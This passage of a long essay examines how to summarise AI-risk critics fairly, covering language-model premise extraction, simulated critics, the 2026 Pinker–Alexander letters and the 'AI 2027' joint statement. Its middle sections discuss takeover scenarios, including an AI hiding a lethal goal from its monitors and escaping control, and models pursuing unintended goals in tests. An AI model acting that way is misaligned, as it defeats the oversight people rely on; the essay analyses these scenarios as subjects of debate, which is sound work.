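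Richards and colleagues would have a clearer complaint. They argued that a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity because it would depend on people for energy and computer chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. The reconstruction omits this claim about what the machine would want and includes only the claim about what people could do, so rebutting all five checkpoints would not answer their argument.

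Swoboda and colleagues say they are "less concerned with exegetic accuracy" and attribute none of the premises to the people they quote. Their paper is therefore a good test of whether an argument works, but it would be unfair to cite it as a refutation of Pinker.

### Press quotations and old texts

Journalists often print two or three sentences from a long conversation, so a reader can't tell which reason mattered most to the speaker. Swoboda and colleagues quote a 2024 interview in which Melanie Mitchell gave three reasons in a row. She called the danger speculative, said of a superintelligent system that "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values", and complained that the subject distracts from more important things. The quotation is valuable because her second reason is close to an objection that 80,000 Hours answered without naming anyone who holds it. But none of the three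 reconstructed arguments covers her second reason, and the interview doesn't show which reason she would give up last.

A short quotation can even make someone seem to support a view they reject. Another of the three, the Argument from Human Frailty, concludes that there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios in which AI takes over. The paper supports this partly with a remark by Geoffrey Hinton about political actors misusing AI. But a person can worry about both misuse and takeover, and Hinton is among the best-known people who fear that AI could escape human control. The same paper opens by describing how he left Google to speak about the dangers.

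A single text may also contain only one of an author's objections. Swoboda and colleagues cite a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad for the claim that existential risk distracts from present harms. Someone who read only that post would miss his separate doubts about instrumental convergence, which bear much more directly on his very low estimate of the risk.

An old text may no longer reflect what a critic thinks, because the critic has changed their mind or the world has changed. By 2023, Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk, though he was thinking mainly of misuse, so a reply to his 2016 question would no longer address his view. In a 2015 interview quoted in the 2023 survey, the computer scientist Michael Littman compared work on the safety of general AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Researchers can now test safety measures on systems that break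 into real companies, so Littman might no longer make that comparison. Sceptics should be equally wary of attributing an old story about paperclips to everyone who now worries about AI.

### Extracting premises with language models

Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong have automated this kind of reconstruction. For *Why They Disagree*, they gave language models nearly every episode of Lex Fridman's podcast up to March 2026. Two models separately summarised each guest's views on the risks of AI, then listed the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model compared the two outputs and produced a final version. This yielded 1,943 conclusions, about 76% of which depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated.

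The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the basic points where they contradicted each other. On average, about 40% of these points were about causes and effects, 26% were forecasts, 19% were about present or past facts, and only 11% were about values. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants also disagreed mainly about what would happen and why.

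The researchers work through one pair, LeCun and Yampolskiy. The models found that both men regard extinction as unacceptable and traced their dispute to three questions:

- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Could good AI systems defeat the ones that go wrong?
- People have usually found countermeasures to new technologies, but does this apply to a disaster that allows no second chance?

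These would be good questions to put to either man, and neither had to take part in finding them. But the method finds only claims that contradict each other. LeCun also said on the podcast that nobody has much reason to give AI a drive to dominate, and he had made a similar point in his Facebook post. None of Yampolskiy's extracted premises is about that, so it doesn't appear among their disagreements. A belief that someone repeats for years is a plausible crux, even if a particular opponent never mentions it.

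In the extracted premises, Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to complex software with no bugs for a hundred years. These premises mostly support the conclusion that nobody can *guarantee* safety. A sceptic could agree and still think disaster very unlikely. To find out why Yampolskiy thinks disaster is likely, someone would have to look elsewhere in his work or ask him.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning, accepted 196 without reservation and found nothing invented. But they worked from the models' summaries of the conversations, so they couldn't tell what the summaries had left out or distorted. The researchers fill in unstated premises by assuming that each speaker meant to be coherent, which is a form of charity and has the same weakness. They say they are studying the reasons people express, which may differ from the ones that led to their opinions.

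### Simulated critics

A reader could also ask a language model to answer as the critic would. How well this works depends on what information the model has about the person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested the approach on 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and opinions, and participants also filled in surveys. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict their answers to 150 General Social Survey questions on topics such as politics, religion and family.

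| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Age, race, politics and other demographic facts | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| The two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting from someone's demographic group was hardly better than guessing the most common answer. The interview added nine points, and most of that gain remained when the researchers deleted 80% of the transcript at random. But the interviews covered a whole life, and contained the answer, or a basis for inferring it, for about half the questions. A critic's three essays on AI, by contrast, may contain nothing about whether inspectors could catch a dangerous system.

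Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, are more pessimistic. They split each answer into two parts:

person's answer = average answer to the question + person's deviation from the average

Suppose sceptics give the first step of the argument for catastrophe a 30% chance on average, but Ben gives it 90%. A model that predicts 30% for every sceptic may have a small average error, but it misses that Ben already accepts the step, which is what a concerned reader most needs to know about him. Ahn and colleagues found this pattern in four large datasets. The models' predictions explained only 2% to 11% of the variation in how people's answers deviated from the average, and using the average answer for everyone was more accurate in all four.

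Much of the rest wasn't random. When people answered the same questions again about four weeks later, their earlier answers recovered 58% of the stable, question-specific differences between them, while the model recovered about 10%. The model recovered roughly a quarter on questions about support for particular policies and almost none on most others. These models had no long interviews to work from and were mostly older than the one Park and colleagues used, which may explain why the two studies differ. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem when models predict personality from people's own writing. Most predictions stay close to the average person, with GPT-4 a partial exception.

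Asking a model to play "an AI sceptic" is even riskier. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people. Some people answered as members of a group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. For several groups, the models sounded more like the imitators than the members. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it talked about being unable to see the crowds at the border. The models' answers also varied less than those of real members.

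Wang and colleagues think this happens because writers seldom state their own identity, so text that names a group is often by outsiders. They studied groups such as women and disabled people, but the same could easily be true of sceptics. Much of the text that begins "Skeptics claim" is by groups like PauseAI, which go on to disagree with the claim. The researchers got somewhat better results by giving the model a typical name instead of a racial label, since names do appear beside people's own words. A model playing LeCun, given his writing, should therefore do better than one playing a generic sceptic. How well it imitates his style might still differ from how accurately it gives his objections. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes an experiment in which experts on Daniel Dennett tried to pick his real answers from among four imitations by GPT-3 and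 succeeded only 51% of the time.

A simulated critic would be most useful if it could predict what would change the real critic's mind, but the evidence is discouraging. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. They took 3,016 pairs of replies, in which one had changed the poster's mind and the other had not, and asked eight models to judge each reply separately. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas the posters were more often persuaded by something new. A human reader might not have done much better from a single post. But the models agreed with each other far more than with the humans, so consulting several gives little protection against error.

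Sceptics may be especially hard for language models to simulate because their views are far from the average. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that models given people's demographic details, personality traits and familiarity with a topic predicted too few strong opinions in either direction.

### Checking an inference

The simplest safeguard is to copy the critic's exact words and keep them separate from anything the reader has added. Kassis (2026, mimeo) tested this on simulated experts. When a model wrote an expert's profile from memory, the persona misstated the expert's documented positions in one to four of 20 answers. Profiles built from quotations that software had checked against the original text led to no such errors. The software rejected 13% of the quotations the model had extracted, so anyone using a model to collect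 a critic's remarks should look up each one in the source. The test covered only four experts and only their published positions, not ones a reader has to infer.

Each quotation also needs a date and, if it came from an interview, the question that prompted it. The reader should then look for anything the critic has written since. Before opening the critic's latest essay, the reader can quickly test their understanding by writing down what it will probably say about each step of the argument, then counting the mistakes. Someone relying only on Schmidt's 2016 remark would have failed this test in 2023.

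It is best to send the summary to the critic before publishing it. In a letter to Pinker, the reader could quote his sentence about the doomsday computer and explain that they take him to believe people will recognise such a machine in time, though he never wrote this. Asking only whether the summary is fair would have the same weakness as Rapoport's first rule. The reader would learn more by asking whether he would worry if companies turned out to be unable to recognise dangerous systems, and what he would say then. If he doesn't reply, the reader can still publish what he wrote and when, and label the added premise as a guess.

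## The exchange between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

In October 2026 Scott Alexander published a long letter to Steven Pinker on his blog, telling Pinker that his public writing about AI had been dishonourable. The two men had disagreed about AI, mostly politely, since at least 2022, and by late November they had published three open letters and essays answering each other. They often quote each other, so readers can compare what one man wrote with what the other took him to mean.

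### The 2018 book and its first critics

Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, set out his doubts about AI risk in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), in a chapter on existential threats. His main argument was that people confuse intelligence with motivation. He described intelligence as the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, which doesn't make anyone want a particular goal. He argued that humans are aggressive because natural selection made them so, and that engineers have no need to copy that. He cited women as evidence that a mind can be intelligent without wanting to conquer.

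Pinker also objected to treating intelligence as an elixir that can solve any problem, because knowledge comes from testing ideas against the world. He thought a machine that turned people into paperclips would have to be brilliant enough to take over the world yet too stupid to understand its instructions. He expected engineers to test a system before putting it in charge of anything important.

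The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made the paperclip example famous, agrees with Pinker that intelligence and motivation are separate. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. People worried about AI risk conclude that a very capable system might have a goal nobody would want, and that instrumental convergence would give it a reason to seek power even without an urge to dominate. So Pinker's argument works against the claim that a machine would become ambitious because it had become intelligent, but it doesn't address the possibility that a machine would need power to complete a mundane task.

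Pinker also complained that writers on technological risk ignore the psychological harm of a "drumbeat of doom", since people who think humanity is finished may see no point in making sacrifices. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most of the respondents who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that the future looked grim and that they had to focus on themselves and their loved ones. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* quotes the passage and calls the phrase "drumbeat of doom" misleading.

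The survey is weak evidence for Pinker's point, because gloomy people may give gloomy answers whether or not anyone has warned them. Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley also reported in their paper on the survey that almost 80% of all respondents thought people needed to change their way of life to create a better future. The objection is also consistent with every step of the argument for catastrophe, since someone could think the risk was high and still want people to talk about it less.

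Several early critics liked the rest of the book. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow* welcomed Pinker's work as a counterweight to unsupported cynicism about human nature. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) agreed with him that resources are limited, but pointed out that whether to spend some on AI depends on whether the risk is serious, which was the question in dispute. It added that past failed predictions are no reason to dismiss every new one, and that Pinker should have answered the careful case for AI safety.

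Phil Torres, who studies existential risk, was harsher. A commenter under *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* praised Torres for tracing quotations taken out of context, but found the essay too uncharitable for public communication. The commenter thought Pinker was mostly an ally and suggested that the 80,000 Hours podcast invite him on. Torres instead wrote a Salon article telling readers to look for errors Pinker might have concealed on purpose. Pinker's side replied in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). By then the argument was partly about Pinker's honesty, as it was again in 2026.

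### The 2022 debate with Aaronson

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was a friendlier opponent. He had answered Pinker's questions about information and entropy while Pinker was writing the book, and his *Review of Steven Pinker’s Enlightenment Now* had a lot of praise for it. In June 2022 the two published *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, which grew out of emails with Alexander, Gary Marcus (an AI critic) and others about whether larger versions of GPT-3 could eventually do all human intellectual work. In his introduction, Aaronson wrote that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

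Pinker thought most descriptions of artificial general intelligence were either mystical or circular, because they defined it as being smarter than humans without explaining "smarter". He added that he wasn't talking about *g*, the statistical factor psychologists use to describe how people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He compared *g* to horsepower, which is a meaningful measurement but doesn't explain how a car moves.

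Some readers concluded that Pinker did not know the basic arguments for AI risk. He had given them grounds in 2018, when he argued against Bostrom that intelligence is separate from motivation, a view Bostrom shares. But the 2022 debate was mainly about what intelligence is and whether scaling would produce more of it, so it was poor evidence of what Pinker knew about instrumental convergence.

A more sympathetic reader blogged about the second round, in July, in *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022). He pointed out that Pinker has done a lot of research on regular and irregular verbs, which involves working out mental mechanisms in detail. A scientist with that background may distrust any claim about how much intelligence a system has until somebody explains how it works. If so, Pinker's resistance comes from a professional habit,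 and reading more essays about AI risk would not remove it.

### Two months of letters

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He wrote in a letter that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) says this letter is probably why many people had recently started to hear about such worries. Twelve days after the resignation, Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him on X to a public debate.

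Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined on 26 September and summarised his arguments instead. On 6 October came the reply, Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, which takes Pinker's arguments in order. Pinker's rejoinder of 23 November was several times longer than his first letter: Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

### What each man means by intelligence

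Pinker's list began with the concept of intelligence. He wrote that in doom scenarios, intelligence is "a quantity of power" that one can extrapolate from animals through dull and smart humans to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

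Alexander took this mainly as a denial that AI will keep getting smarter. He replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass humans. He said his argument needs nothing more complicated than that. This clarifies his claim, because a system can be smarter than every human without being omniscient.

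Alexander then went through Pinker's record. In 2022 Marcus had shown that GPT-3 could not calculate how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then one more. Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures, but GPT-4 did. In 2023 Pinker told the Harvard Gazette that he doubted AI would "improve exponentially". Alexander concluded that at every stage Pinker seemed to find it implausible that AI would get more intelligent than it already was. That overstates the 2023 remark, since a person can doubt exponential improvement and still expect improvement. Still, the remark has held up poorly, because the length of software tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially on METR's measure.

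Alexander also appealed to *g*. Researchers have found something like it in rats, primates and birds, and the AI models that are best at translating also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. This is good evidence that it makes sense to call one model smarter than another. But Pinker had accepted *g* as a measurement in 2022 and denied only that it was a mechanism. He had also discussed it with the writer Richard Hanania in emails that Hanania published as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. The evidence from animals and AI models doesn't show how far an ability can go before it reaches a limit.

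Pinker named the need for experiments as the limit. Alexander's most impressive example, an internal OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, doesn't test this, because mathematics doesn't require laboratory experiments. A system inventing a new pathogen would have to find out how the pathogen behaves in living cells, and greater intelligence wouldn't make those cells grow faster. Pinker could therefore concede every point about GPT-9 and still keep this objection.

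The need for experiments is a weaker objection to the scenario Pinker quotes in November. In that story the AI runs the world for years, with factories and the trust of governments, before it attacks, so it would have had plenty of time for experiments. A concerned reader should ask Pinker whether he thinks the need for experiments would prevent a takeover or only delay it.

### What a machine would want

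Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review in the voice of the libertarian novelist, compares Alexander's letter with Pinker's November essay. In substance Robbins reports these positions:

| Question | Pinker | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| What is intelligence? | A mechanism, not an elixir | Something AI could have much more of than humans do |
| Does AI's need for human-made chips and electricity protect us? | Yes, it is a kind of insurance | No, because people will hand over control |
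| Is an estimate of 25 to 30% meaningful? | No, such numbers are "moods with decimal points" | Yes, it is worth calculating |
| Should people worry that AI systems suffer? | No, the concern is "depraved" | Perhaps, since researchers have found a "pain vector" inside a model |

Robbins also reports that Alexander thinks a machine can have goals its builders never intended. That claim is about training, and Pinker's 2018 argument doesn't contradict it, because a goal can come from somewhere other than intelligence. Yet Pinker's question from 2018, whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, is still prominent. It appears in the summary of *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), his podcast interview with Michael Shermer four days after the essay. Alexander could answer no without weakening his case. It would be more informative to ask Pinker what he makes of models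 that pursue unintended goals in tests, and whether engineers will always be able to train such goals away.

The disagreement about chips and electricity is over step 4 of the argument for catastrophe, and it is more about what companies will choose to do than about the machines. If companies let AI run power stations and chip factories because it does so more cheaply, AI's dependence on people for power and chips will no longer protect us. Pinker would presumably expect companies to keep people in charge. Both men could see who was right by watching who runs these plants over the next few years.

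The quarrel over machine suffering is separate from the question of whether AI will kill anyone. People might or might not care about the welfare of machines, whatever they believe about extinction. Alexander compared those who doubt that machines can suffer to the surgeons who once operated on babies without anaesthetic, which probably made the rest of the conversation harder.

### Pinker's six steps

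Pinker's November essay goes beyond his earlier writing by listing what he thinks would have to happen before AI killed everyone. In 网易's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation, the steps are roughly these:

1. Someone builds a superhuman AI that can invent things like airborne, self-spreading killer nanobacteria on its own.
2. It adopts the goal, or the sub-goal, of killing every man, woman and child.
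3. It hides this from the engineers who build, test and monitor it, and escapes their control.
4. It acquires the physical means to kill more than eight billion people, including those in remote villages, submarines and bunkers.
5. It overcomes resistance from governments, armies, health services, other AI systems and everyone who wants to live.
6. It carries out the whole plan perfectly in a world full of surprises.

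Pinker calculates that Alexander's 30% estimate requires each of the six steps to have a probability of about 82%, because 0.82 to the sixth power is about 0.30. An estimate of 20% would require about 76% per step. Shermer made the same kind of argument years earlier, as did the sceptical forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, but Pinker's version has the advantage that an opponent can answer it line by line.

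The arithmetic is right if the six steps are equally likely, but they may not be. Someone who gives 70% to each of the first three and 95% to each of the last three also arrives at 29%. That pattern is not absurd, because the last three steps concern an AI that is already superhuman, hostile and free, and weapons and soldiers would be less of an obstacle to it than to today's systems. Someone else might think that even such an AI would find it hard to kill people in submarines. To know which steps Alexander and Pinker disagree about, we would need each of them to give a probability for every step, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

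The word "sub-goal" in the second step shows that by 2026 Pinker knew the argument from instrumental convergence, whatever readers thought in 2022. But the step is still too narrow. Earlier in the essay, he describes a story by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which the AI may keep expanding its factories until the waste heat boils the oceans. In that version, people die as a side effect, and the AI never needs to aim to kill them. Bostrom's paperclip machine, which Pinker also cites, uses human bodies as raw material.

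The outcome in his last step is also narrow. He mentions a story by Joshua Clymer in which an AI takes over and 3% of humanity survives. With about 250 million people left alive, this wouldn't meet Pinker's condition that everyone dies, but Carlsmith would call it an existential catastrophe if the survivors never regained power. Alexander might say the chain doesn't describe what he fears and still assign a high probability to humanity losing control of the world.

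Pinker takes these stories from other writers, whom he names. But an author usually tells such a story to show that a catastrophe is possible, not to predict how it will happen. Each added detail makes a story less probable, so a reader who finds nanobacteria in the jet stream ridiculous has learned little about the chance of losing control of AI in some other way. Concerned writers who publish detailed accounts of the end of the world are partly to blame when critics discuss the details.

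### Alexander's odds and the year 2027

Pinker writes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, and links to a post for each figure. The higher figure is from 2023, when Alexander estimated about 33% and admitted that he went back and forth more than he could justify. Robbins gives Alexander's current estimate as 25 to 30%. Pinker's range is therefore fair, but it combines estimates from different years, which might make Alexander look less certain at any one time than he was.

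It is reasonable to complain that such probability estimates only reflect people's moods, because survey answers change so much with the wording of the questions. But the complaint applies to both sides. When Pinker calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", he is also estimating a probability, and leaving out the number makes his estimate harder to check but no more reliable.

Pinker is less careful with dates. He opens his essay with the ending of "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI exterminates humanity with biological weapons. He then says that Alexander has given no dates for extinction, but that 2027, "about six weeks from now", was the authors' most likely year when they published the scenario. A reader would probably take this to mean the most likely year for extinction. The sentence he quotes comes from a note on the scenario's website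 about when someone would build artificial general intelligence. In the scenario, the AI kills people in mid-2030, as the passage at the top of Pinker's essay says.

The Chinese translation shows how such a slip can get worse. It says that the authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for this ending, and a little later it has Pinker ask whether AI might kill the last humans within weeks. A Chinese reader would think this had been predicted, though nobody had done so.

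The group behind the scenario still expects something important in 2027. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports that the group's 10 November update forecasts an AI that year that can match an employee of an AI company and might then be able to improve itself. It also quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who sees perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI will stop people from living normally within a year. Pinker could have quoted Shlegeris's estimate accurately and made much the same point about how soon some people expect disaster.

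### Personal attacks

On the day of his challenge, Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or boosting other people who said, that people fear AI only because they are male, that nobody can trust them because of their unconventional lives, and that they are paranoid. Pinker replied that he had never publicly disagreed with Alexander, let alone called him "paranoid" or a "weird moron". He apologised for any accidental offence but stood by the word "preposterous" because, he said, attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

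Alexander complained about remarks on a group he belongs to, including remarks by others that Pinker had shared. Pinker's denial covers only remarks that he himself made about Alexander, so both can be accurate. To settle the dispute, someone would have to go through Pinker's posts and separate the ones he wrote from the ones he shared.

The item about men on Alexander's list has a counterpart in Pinker's 2018 book, a joke about women. The joke supports a serious premise, that high intelligence doesn't require a wish to dominate. But a man who has spent years worrying about instrumental convergence may hear it as a suggestion that his worry is a form of machismo. If a critic repeats only the joke, readers get the insult without the premise.

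Alexander was openly personal in return. He told Pinker that he would answer the arguments "out of obligation" and then move on to impugning his honour. Years earlier he took a different approach, in a passage included in *Steven Pinker*, a page of quotations. He said that readers should treat Pinker as a source of ideas to judge one by one, rather than ask whether to respect him, and that they can quickly reject the false ones. Pinker wrote in 2021 that a typical Alexander essay was better reasoned and wittier than 99% of the opinion pieces in the mainstream media (Pinker 2021, *A typical essay by Scott Alexander is deeper, better reasoned, better referenced*). They began the autumn with more goodwill than most opponents have, but a quarrel about manners still took up a good part of the letters.

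### Letters or a stage

Pinker refused to debate because he thinks staged debates reduce a complicated issue to two sides, reward clever put-downs, bring out people's urge to dominate, and produce a result that depends on who happens to be in the audience. Alexander had called him a veteran of dozens of debates, but Pinker says he has done only one of this kind, with an audience vote. He and Matt Ridley won it against Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton. Pinker recalls that Gladwell opened by calling his hair effeminate. He likes bets, but would rather bet on a verifiable prediction than on how many listeners change their minds.

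Alexander agrees that such debates are bad for finding the truth, and says he never proposed one for that purpose. He wanted to read Pinker's own words to him on a stage and ask "Really?" after each sentence.

The great advantage of letters here is that Alexander quoted Pinker's paragraph about intelligence before answering it, so readers can see that it contains a claim about experiments and check whether the reply addresses it. In a live debate, the claim would have gone by in ten seconds. A writer can also look up what the other person said in 2022, as both Pinker's opponents and his defenders should. Even so, letters aren't necessarily a good way to find out what an opponent believes.

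But each man decided which questions to answer, and at what length. In person, Pinker could have asked straight away whether Alexander thought an AI could invent a weapon without experiments, but by letter a question like that takes weeks. An open letter also has an audience, so put-downs are almost as rewarding as they are on stage, and both men used them. Alexander joked that he had proposed a debate only because California doesn't allow duels. Pinker borrowed the "Really? Really?" for the heading of his essay's first part.

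A private video call is another alternative to letters, besides the format Pinker rejected. The calls in the 2023 forecasting study often had a moderator and never had an audience. Nobody has run an experiment that compares letters, debates and moderated calls on AI risk, so any ranking of them is a guess. This exchange suggests that quoting the other person before replying helps, and that it would probably help more if someone could interrupt.

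### Which premises became clearer

Robbins was too harsh when he complained that readers could see that one man was frightened and the other calm but had little idea what they were arguing about. Alexander committed himself to a modest claim about intelligence that doesn't depend on omniscience, and Pinker listed six steps that he thinks extinction requires. In 2018 a concerned reader had to guess which of these steps Pinker doubted most, but readers can now use his list to ask him.

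It is much less clear how much of Pinker's scepticism depends on his view of AI progress. Most of Alexander's evidence on the first argument concerns failed predictions about what language models could do. If Pinker gave up the prediction that Alexander refuted, and now gave the first of his six steps a probability of 100%, five others would remain, and he might be nearly as unworried as before. To find out, someone could ask him how worried he will be if GPT-9 does everything that a scientist can do at a screen.

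It is also unclear whether Alexander's 25 to 30% covers only the death of every human, as Pinker assumes, or includes futures in which people survive under the rule of machines. The six steps address the first possibility but leave out much of the second.

Pinker and Alexander agree on more than their tone suggests. By Robbins's account, both regard AI as dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose an immediate ban, although Alexander would accept a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fell short. Pinker's safeguards include making companies pay for harm, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. According to 网易's introduction to the translation, Pinker fears that talk of doom distracts people from real dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and AI agents that get out of control. The last is close to what Alexander fears. They disagree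 about whether an agent that escaped its makers would remain a problem for police and engineers or could become impossible to stop.

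## Other public disputes about what each side believes

Pinker and Alexander worked out each other's views mainly from published remarks, and neither asked the other to approve a summary first. In 2025, two groups that disagreed at least as sharply about AI wrote down together what they both believed.

### A statement that both sides wrote

In April 2025 two forecasts of AI came out within two weeks of each other. "AI 2027", the scenario that Alexander co-wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes AI systems that take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect its effects to be large but gradual, because companies, laws and habits take a long time to adapt.

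That November, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who had talked to all of them, wrote the first draft, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied it represented their views. Some of the work began at a two-day workshop in July, where Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

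Much of the agreement depended on the definition of "strong AGI". The group used the term to mean AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides think AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within the next decade. So they had little reason to argue about the word "normal", and could discuss when strong AGI might arrive and what would slow it down.

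| Subject | Both sides | AI 2027 group | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | Probably not before 2029 | More likely than not within a decade | Not soon, because it needs slow feedback from the real world |
| Benchmarks | AI may beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | Some tests are important evidence about automating AI research | High scores don't show that AI can do the job |
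| Everyday tasks | AI may still bungle a flight booking in 2029 | Probably fixed within 10 years | Likely to take much longer |
| Safety | Alignment is unsolved, so treat every system as possibly misaligned | Other controls will fail against strong AGI | Other controls will help to manage AI |
| AI that improves AI | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Could cause an explosion of new abilities | Outside limits, such as a lack of real-world data, could hold it back |

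The fourth row matters most for existential risk. It concerns whether people can notice and correct a problem in time, which is step 4 of the argument for catastrophe. The two sides agree on the facts about today's systems but disagree about whether present safeguards would still work on much stronger systems.

Two sides can also agree on something false. The group predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Less than a year later, OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The group may not have counted mathematics as science, but the forecast now looks much less likely to be right. Because both sides had accepted it, the mistake doesn't show which of them understands AI better, although it fits fast progress better than slow progress.

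The statement's headings are broader than the text below them. According to one heading, AIs must not make important decisions or control critical systems, but the agreement below it covers only current AIs. In a footnote, the AI 2027 group adds that it might make sense to hand over important responsibilities later, once people have rigorously shown that a system is safe. A critic who quoted only the heading would attribute a permanent ban to people who don't support one.

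The statement doesn't give each side's cruxes. A reader asked in the comments what evidence from the next two or three years would change each side's mind. The reader also asked whether AI that did 60 to 70% of the work of AI research, while humans supplied the ideas, would be enough for the rapid acceleration in "AI 2027". The group said only that it was working on ways to tell the two futures apart early. According to a forum comment under *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan had once said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would be such evidence. This account is second-hand, but it includes a date, so someone could now ask him whether any current assistant qualifies.

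### An accurate summary that missed the crux

Two months before the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) tried to correct misreadings of their earlier essay in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Many readers had taken "normal" to mean dull or predictable. Others had come to agree with the essay because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them that summer, which Narayanan and Kapoor found strange, since they had never argued that AI would stop improving. Their claim is that AI does good or harm only when people deploy it, so society has many chances to shape the effects however fast the technology improves. Whether a new model is a disappointment or a breakthrough is therefore not evidence for or against their view.

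This makes the view harder to refute, but it can still be tested. They cite usage figures, for example that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on a given day. A concerned reader is more likely to change their minds with evidence that hospitals and law firms are quickly handing over real decisions to AI than with another mathematical proof.

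Alexander had already written a long reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They thought he wrote it in good faith but mostly talked past them. The reply, AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible, and that people can control AI without aligning it. These are fair summaries. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined", and say that control without alignment doesn't seem particularly hard.

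They objected that Alexander had misjudged which claims mattered. He was surprised that they hardly discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, because much of his own forecast depends on it. They said little about it because they think the main obstacles lie outside the AI, in laws, institutions and the need for real-world experience, which a better design can't remove. But they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. By the forecasters' measure, that makes it at least a small crux for them too, so Alexander had some reason to press them on it.

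Another misunderstanding came from the word "human". Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that evolution on the African savannah never selected for forecasting, so there is no reason to think humans are near the limit. But Narayanan and Kapoor count tools, data and training as part of human ability, and had devoted a section of their essay to explaining this. They were uncharitable in return, asking whether he thought they meant that a time traveller from the savannah could predict elections.

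They declined to answer him point by point because they feared they would talk past him too. They prefer moderated conversations and had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year. In these conversations, people can clear up misunderstandings immediately, and they can risk asking a stupid question because someone edits the conversation before publication. Pinker and Alexander had neither advantage. The only evidence that this format works is the participants' own impression, but the joint statement at least shows that these opponents could agree on a text after talking.

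### Direction, speed and scale

A sceptic who says "I don't believe the hype" might be rejecting any of several claims. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) offers a way to find out which. He lists three beliefs common among people who work on AI safety and observes that each combines a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast and how far it will go. The table shows both claims for each belief.

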